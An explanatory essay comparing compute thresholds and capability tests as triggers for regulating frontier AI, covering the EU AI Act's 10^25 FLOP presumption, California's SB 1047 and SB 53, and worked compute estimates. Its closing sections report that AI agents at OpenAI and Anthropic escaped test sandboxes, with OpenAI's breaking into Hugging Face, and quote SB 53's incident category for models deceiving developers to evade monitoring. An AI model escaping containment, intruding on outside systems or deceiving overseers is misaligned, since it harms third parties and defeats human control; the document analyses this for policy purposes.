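# Regulating AI by how it was built or by what it can do

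## What a regulatory trigger is and the two kinds compared here

Since 2023 governments have been writing rules for the most powerful general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Legislators worry that these abilities could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, or that people might lose control of such a model. Most AI models are far too weak to pose these risks. A law that covered all of them would put a student's translation program under the same supervision as a system that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so legislators have to specify which models their rules cover. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, starts from this need to identify the models that warrant a regulator's attention.

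A regulatory trigger is the condition that brings a model, or the company that develops it, under a legal duty. The duty might be to notify an authority, test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents, or protect the model against theft. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, split the drafting of such a law into five questions: which risks the law should counter, which models could pose them, which measurable feature those models share, at what value of that feature the law should begin to apply, and what developers of models above that value must do. The feature and its value together form the trigger, and the answer to the last question is the duty.

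It helps to distinguish triggers from duties because much criticism of triggers is about the duties that follow. A crude trigger does little harm if it only requires a letter to the regulator, but a lot if it bans release. Heim and Koessler conclude that a rough measure should trigger only cheap and reversible duties, and that costly duties need a better measure. Older laws often work this way. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks it creates for society. The threshold is a way to choose which platforms to examine, and crossing it doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous.

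### Process-based and behaviour-based triggers

A process-based trigger depends on how developers made a model. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes a model above this threshold matches the most advanced ones. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

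A trigger can also depend on training data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Another possible trigger is lineage, meaning which earlier models a model descends from. Under California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, further training of a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it used more than 3×10^25 operations, and a derivative of the original if it used less.

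A behaviour-based trigger looks at what a model does, or can do, when people test or use it. Its main tool is the capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do a specified task, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software or helping a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or duties apply. Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and further training. A strong model can therefore appear weak if testers make little effort. Regulators can also look at a model's ordinary outputs, such as its answers to a fixed list of questions, or at incidents, meaning harm and near misses after release.

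### Counting the operations

Developers train a large language model in two stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, gives the usual definitions. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text, and picks up most of its knowledge. Post-training is all the training after that, which teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding.

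Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Developers also use distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model so that the student gains much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost.

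For pretraining there is a standard estimate of the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) used to process each token, and D is the number of training tokens. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. It then runs backwards through the network to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, another 4. Researchers still use the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), for example, applies it to over a dozen openly available models.

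Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's report, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active on every token, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure. The second example needs one more step. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that model has 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion of them work on any one token. This design is a "mixture of experts", in which the model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Only the active parameters cost operations, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens:

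6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of Llama's total and falls below the EU's threshold, which Llama exceeds. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and rank the two models in the opposite order.

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and the share of peak speed the chips achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts that share at between 20% and 60% for language models. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining. Over that time, the other estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations works out to about 3.4 × 10^14 per second per chip, roughly a third of the peak for 16-bit arithmetic. But DeepSeek did much of the work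 in 8-bit arithmetic, where the peak is about twice as high. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would get 7.7 × 10^24 operations, more than double the other estimate.

Gaps of this size are normal. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The uncertainty is much greater when developers publish little. Epoch AI's most confident estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its speculative ones, including the one for GPT-4, by a factor of about 31. A factor of 1.4 rarely matters for a threshold set at a power of ten, but a factor of 31 can put even a model far from the threshold on the wrong side of it.

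### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's post-training was small, taking 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for the whole job. But during post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning skill into V3 from another of its models, DeepSeek-R1. The 3.3 × 10^24 figure leaves out the operations used to build R1, as well as those used in DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs.

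*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with policy writers from Google DeepMind, gives a longer list of omissions. It includes generating synthetic training text with another model, which took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining for Microsoft's phi-4, and training reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. It also includes the compute and tools a model uses after release. OpenAI's o1 shows how much these omissions can matter. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier GPT-4o, with reasoning training that used under 10% of the original pretraining compute. The score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48% to 77%, in part because o1 also spends longer on each answer.

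Experts disagree about which computation a legal count should include. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining. Fine-tuning then usually added about 1%, and developers repeat it so often that recounting each time would be burdensome. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, preferred to count by default all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters. By then, around 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute had gone into post-training, a shift they say they probably would not have foreseen a year earlier. Experts agree more about what to exclude. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, excludes abandoned versions of a model in its *Issue Brief*, as do Erben and colleagues. The Forum also excludes calculations that a computer repeats only to save memory, since they don't make the model more capable.

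### Compute, capability and risk

Even a perfect count of operations would not measure danger directly. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these relationships is imprecise, and the imprecision adds up across the three.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds by where they sit on this chain. A compute threshold sits at the start. Compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect stand-in for risk, and they would use it only as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look. A capability threshold sits closer to the harm, and they would use it to decide when a developer must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold sits at the end and directly sets how much harm, at what probability,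 is too much. In United States aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, but nobody can yet estimate an AI model's risk reliably enough to use them directly, because the risk depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues would therefore have companies use risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely on the capability thresholds. Compute thresholds are process-based triggers, and capability thresholds are behaviour-based triggers. A risk threshold is neither, since a model's risk can change without any change to the model.

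### Two errors and four properties

Any trigger that stands in for risk will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes both errors for compute. Evaluators can be overwhelmed by large models with only benign abilities, while a small model with a harmful ability goes unnoticed. The second error is a real concern. The Institute for Law & AI's article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including some known chemical agents. Specialised scientific models like this can need very little compute.

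Moving a threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. A lower compute threshold misses fewer dangerous models but catches more harmless ones. The number of models above a given threshold also grows quickly. By the same article's count, two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, and over 200 had by the time of writing. Capability tests involve the same tradeoff. Tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities let a dangerous model through, while a threshold that ignores how likely anyone is to misuse an ability can stop a model that would have done no harm. Catching a harmless model is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one, because its developer can run the tests and ask for relief, as Heim and Koessler think the law should allow, whereas there may be nobody with a duty to examine a model that was missed.

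How often a trigger errs is therefore one thing to ask about it. Four other properties decide whether it is workable.

Triggers differ in how early anyone can know whether a model meets them. This matters because some duties, like protecting a model against theft, are most valuable during training. A developer can calculate training compute from its plans, and Erben and colleagues think it would typically be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins. Nobody can evaluate capabilities until there is a model to test, and incidents occur only once a model is in use.

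Outsiders also need to be able to check whether a model meets the trigger, or regulators have to take the developer's word for it. Cloud companies can help check compute because they can see roughly how much computing a customer buys without seeing the customer's code or data. An undeclared training run on a company's own chips is much harder to find. To check a capability result, an outsider needs access to the model and enough skill to elicit what it can do.

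Triggers also differ in how hard they are to evade. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer with a given method cannot cut compute without making the model worse, but might lower a benchmark score slightly with almost no loss. Erben and colleagues are more doubtful about compute. They expect every official definition of "cumulative compute" to reward designs that comply on paper while moving the real work outside what the definition covers.

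The last criterion is how well a trigger works over time. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, keeps rising, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. That is a reason to lower the compute threshold. But society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed alarming, and regulators have limited staff, which are both reasons to raise it. Capability tests also become outdated, since nearly every new model may soon pass a benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones today.

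## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, began as a law about uses of AI. Policymakers extended it to the underlying models after ChatGPT launched in 2022 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The rules for models have two tiers. The lower tier covers general-purpose AI models. Any company that puts one on the EU market, which the Act calls a "provider", must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The upper tier covers the most powerful of these models, legally named "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" ("systemic-risk models" for short). Their providers must also look for serious risks to society and reduce them.

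Both tiers have a compute threshold. In both, the underlying legal test is about what the model can do.

### General-purpose models and the 10^23 line

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A small company may struggle to tell whether its model fits that description, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simpler test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

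The Commission picked 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and the preamble to the Act treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The eight sample models in the guidelines took between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 operations. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the draft guidelines set the line at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic groups and nonprofits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

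A model's actual abilities override the shortcut when the two conflict. A model that only transcribes speech generates text, but it falls outside the tier because it does one job, even if it took 10^24 operations to train. An unusually versatile model is included even if its training took fewer than 10^23 operations. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

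### The legal test in Article 51

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can enter the upper tier. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This trigger is based on behaviour, since the article calls for technical tools, including benchmarks, to establish whether a model has such capabilities. The second way is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

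The figure of 10^25 appears only in the article's second paragraph, as a presumption of high-impact capabilities that the provider can try to rebut.

In practice, the EU relies almost entirely on the presumption, because the European Commission has not yet specified which benchmarks count. The Commission's guidelines explain that, until it does, a provider must notify it only if a model exceeds 10^25 operations or if the provider makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Both conditions are measured in compute, so the EU currently uses a process-based trigger to apply a test that is formally behaviour-based.

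Suppose a company uses 5×10^24 operations to train a model as good as the best in the world. Read literally, Article 51 puts that model in the upper tier at once. But on the Commission's reading, the company has no duty to report it, so the Commission would have to find the model itself.

The two standards also diverge over time. The Commission expects the ability needed to count among "the most advanced models" to rise as models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 operations until someone changes it. A model trained with 2×10^25 operations may have been among the best in 2023 and be ordinary now, yet the law still presumes that it is one of the most advanced.

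### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The second trigger matters more. Companies reserve their chips well before a big training run, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total number of operations before pretraining starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two weeks begin then; otherwise, the provider must keep tracking the count.

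The provider has to keep tracking a model's compute for a long time, because the Commission counts everything the same provider does to a model from the large pretraining run onward, before and after release, as part of the same model. A model released at 9×10^24 operations can cross the line a year later through further post-training. The notification is short, giving the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, and explaining how the provider arrived at it.

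The provider may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not belong in the upper tier. Its main available argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission asks for benchmark results as evidence and strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. A provider that notifies before training has no model to test, so it can submit forecasts, for example extrapolations from smaller models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the case should be easier to make at 1.1×10^25 than at 10^26.

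Good safeguards don't exempt a model from the upper tier, even if its provider promises that it will refuse dangerous requests. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses the risk that the tier requires providers to control. This keeps the question of whether a model falls in the tier separate from what its provider must then do. It also removes an incentive to make a model look safe just long enough to avoid supervision.

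The duties still apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model has been in the upper tier all along. Before a rejection, the provider can see the file and respond to a draft decision.

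### Designation below the line

The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier by designating it, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. Models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations enter the tier through designation.

The Commission can also designate a model when the provider should have notified the Commission but did not. The duties then apply retroactively from the day the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider. When the Commission instead designates a model for its capabilities or impact, the duties start on the day it tells the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment of that designation after six months if it has new reasons.

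Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for designation, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reproduces on its website for the Act. Sorted by what they measure, they look like this:

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Kind |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Process |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Process |
| (c) Training compute, or stand-ins such as training cost, time or energy | Process |
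| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Mostly process, since developers choose them, but also a guide to what the model can do |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks, and access to tools | Behaviour |
| (f) Reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users | Neither |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Neither |

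The annex gives no weights and no minimum score, so the Commission has a lot of discretion. The last two criteria concern how widely people use a model, which can change quickly without any change to the model. These criteria resemble the user-based threshold of the Digital Services Act. They reflect a different worry from the one behind 10^25, which is that a mediocre model could do damage that no laboratory test would detect if a hundred million people consult it.

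To help make such criteria usable, the Commission's research service published a set of studies on classifying models by compute, generality, capability, behaviour and reach (Joint Research Centre, 2025). One study proposes the number of people who use a model as a key indicator of systemic risk and offers a method for measuring and reporting it, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. The work has not yet led to rules. Citing an internal document, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission made the criteria for designation a lower priority for the year.

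The EU relies on designation to cover small but dangerous models, which requires someone to recognise such a model with only a loose list of criteria as a guide. The scientific panel that could alert the Commission to such a model is also new. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, at what the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes as its second regular meeting.

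### Which operations count

Whether a model reaches the 10^25 threshold depends on which compute is counted. The preamble to the Act covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, and names pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. From this the European Commission derives a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, not only the compute that directly changed its parameters. The total includes all post-training, such as reinforcement learning. If a developer merges several existing models, it also includes the compute that went into each of them.

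The most detailed rule covers synthetic data. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the provider must count the operations used to generate it, including those for data it discarded. In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the operations used to generate all 100.

The effect can be large. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, the forward part of the 6 in the standard formula. Imagine a company that has a model with 100 billion active parameters write 10 trillion tokens, and then keeps the best tenth:

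generation: 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

training on the tenth it kept: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The second line assumes that the new model has the same number of active parameters. Generation then takes more than three times as many operations as the training that uses its output, and uses up a fifth of the threshold by itself.

Providers may leave out several other kinds of compute:

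- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data
- safety tests and other diagnostics that don't improve the model
- exploratory research, and failed experiments whose results the developer discards
- training the teacher model in distillation
- training helper models, such as reward models
- repeating calculations to save memory

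Most of these exclusions keep the sum manageable. The one for teacher models also, for example, keeps the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 out of DeepSeek-V3's total, which leaves V3 well under the line.

Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Providers can choose how to estimate the total as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin is smaller than the usual gap between the two methods, but a provider that reports 8×10^24 in good faith may still have used 1.04×10^25, which is above the threshold.

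### What follows once a model is over

The provider of a systemic-risk model has four duties beyond those that apply to every general-purpose model. It must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and intrusion. The European Commission makes clear that the partial exemption for openly released models in the lower tier does not extend to systemic-risk models.

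The Act is brief about how to do all this. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta did not.

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to systemic-risk models. Signatories examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and must include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company then evaluates the model to see which tier it falls in. Under the Code, testers should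 draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, so that weak testing doesn't make the model look safer than it is. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Before release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules.

A risk tier is in effect a capability threshold. Providers have to test a model if its training compute crosses the line, and the test results determine what they must do next. Compute is therefore a first filter, but an expensive one for providers, because a company that crosses 10^25 operations with a harmless model still has to run the evaluations and secure its systems unless it successfully contests the classification under Article 52.

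### The threshold in 2026

The Commission can change the number without a new law. Article 51 requires it to adopt "delegated acts" when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and indicators. Through a delegated act, the Commission can amend details of a law unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It could raise or lower the 10^25 figure, or supplement it with a test of behaviour.

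So far it has done neither. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states in September 2025 on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies the burden, and experts including Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April experts and governments were still pressing for a change, and the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

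Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the consolidated text of Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments postpone the duties for high-risk uses of AI, ban systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and reduce paperwork for smaller companies. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

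Erben and colleagues recommended reviewing the threshold at fixed intervals, with regulators and expert groups assessing it between reviews. The Act sets no such timetable for the 10^25 threshold. This gives companies some predictability, since a training run planned today will probably be subject to the same threshold when it finishes. But the upper tier also accumulates models that no longer match the legal definition, and each is removed only if its provider asks and the Commission agrees.

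It is hard to say how many models are already in the tier. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, with allowance for trade secrets, but no official list seems to have appeared by early December 2026. There is also no publicly known case of a successful rebuttal or of a designation below the line. Two second-hand outside counts disagree. The website Tech Jack Solutions reported in April 2026 that Epoch AI's database contained 12 notable models above 10^25, while its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number above 30 a month later. New releases can hardly explain that jump, so the two counts probably used different inclusion rules.

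Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is certainly over the line, but Meta released it in 2024, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The extra time appears to cover a provider's new versions of an old model as well, because the Commission treats all later work on a pretraining run as the same model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

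The duties for newer models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order safeguards, and have a model restricted or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and keeps the formal powers for cases where these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It has few staff for anything more ambitious. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, though the Commission also plans to draw on the scientific panel and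 specialised safety firms. With a team of that size, the number of models above the threshold matters in practice, because time spent on ordinary models leaves less for those that might be dangerous.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed requests about two incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) had got out of test environments at both companies. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according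 to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

The next step may be formal proceedings. According to a Bloomberg report of 4 December, relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission is preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

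The legal difficulty is deciding when the duties begin. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission, however, holds that a model's life, and with it the duty to assess risk, begins with pretraining. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's breach was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

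If the broad reading of the research exemption prevails, early notice will be much less useful to the EU. The Commission would still hear about a large model before training ends, but it could do little about what the model does until the company decides to release it.

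## California's line at 10^26 operations and the Hugging Face breach

California's frontier AI law covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and no others, regardless of what they can do. In the EU, training compute only creates a presumption that a provider can contest. California adopted its rule in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill partly because it covered only the largest models. The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the state concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach.

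### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing. Their developers would have had to work out whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, keep a way to shut it down, and hire outside auditors every year, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the bill also placed duties on companies that supply computing power.

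A model had to meet both conditions, and the cost condition would have loosened the trigger over time. DeepSeek's chips, for example, averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.22 × 10^18 per hour. At that speed, the time needed to reach the compute threshold is:

10^26 ÷ (1.22 × 10^18) ≈ 82 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $164 million, so a developer would pass the cost threshold before the compute threshold. At $1 per chip-hour, the same run costs $82 million and falls outside the bill. The developer could then use about 1.2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. Cheaper computing would have raised the effective threshold, even as better training methods made models of a given size more capable.

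Starting in 2027, a state agency could have reset the compute figure, but the cost figure would have changed only with inflation unless legislators passed a new law. The California State Assembly's committee analysis of SB 1047 presented this as an advantage. It argued that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because they affected only models costing more than $100 million and no regulator could lower that number. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* set a similar cost test for fine-tuned models at $10 million.

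Opponents included OpenAI's leadership and eight members of Congress from California, who wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". When Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024, he objected instead to its "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. The Assembly's analysts saw the high threshold as protection for small companies, but Newsom thought it could leave dangerous models unregulated.

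Both views are reasonable, because one concerns regulating harmless models and the other concerns missing dangerous ones. A $100 million threshold exempts almost every harmless model. It would also have exempted something like MegaSyn, the small drug-discovery tool that researchers used to design toxic molecules. Newsom's objection is a reason to add a second trigger for small, dangerous models, but it doesn't by itself justify leaving the largest models unsupervised.

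### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom had also convened a group of AI researchers and policy experts in 2024, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, describes the report's case against fixed size thresholds, which can miss risky small models and burden harmless large ones. In the summary's examples, a small model that helps people design malware would attract scrutiny, while a larger one that a company uses only to analyse business data might not.

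The experts wanted regulators to consider what a model can do, how it behaves when testers attack it, how much access users have and where people use it. The first two factors measure the model's behaviour, while the others describe its surroundings and can change after release. The report would have used these factors to sort models into tiers, with light transparency rules at the bottom and heavier duties higher up. This fits Newsom's objection better than a compute threshold does, but someone has to test each model before anyone knows its tier.

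Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It adopted much of the expert report's general approach, but legislators kept the threshold of 10^26 operations instead of adopting the report's way of choosing models. Under the law, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government gets some means of checking their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement the law, traces this approach to the expert report.

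The California Department of Technology publishes the law's three definitions, which build on one another:

- A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun training one and intends to use that much compute.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

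The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. A model can therefore cross the threshold through post-training, as in the EU. California, unlike the EU, gives developers no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless and gives officials no power to designate a dangerous model below it.

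The revenue test concerns the company, so it is neither process-based nor behaviour-based. An Assembly committee added a $100 million test to SB 53 in 2025 to protect startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. The test includes affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid it by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But a startup that raises billions from investors and trains an enormous model while earning very little would have only the lighter duties.

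All frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares national rules, explains that the framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model passes a capability threshold. The state doesn't choose those thresholds. SB 53 resembles the EU's system, where compute determines who must test and the company's own capability thresholds determine what follows.

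Newsom vetoed one bill for looking only at large models, then signed another, SB 53, with the same compute threshold and an added test of company size. The two decisions are less inconsistent than they look because the bills impose different duties. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, with no mandatory audits or shutdown mechanism, and a rough trigger does less harm when the duties are light. The legislature also accepted in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need another law.

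The gap was visible within weeks. In October, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), a think tank, noted that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models fell below that line, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable American models.

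### Why the breach was not reportable

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, a large group of agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its role several days later.

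On 10 August an Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Since SB 53 has several thresholds, he could have meant that the models had used too little compute or that the attack was not serious enough.

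The evidence points to the second explanation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), another law firm summary, a critical safety incident includes the first three events below. The law adds a fourth, for deception:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
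2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and less if people are in imminent danger.

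The breach clearly doesn't fit the first three categories. Nobody reported a death or injury, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Losing control of a model isn't enough under the third category, even if the model then attacks another company.

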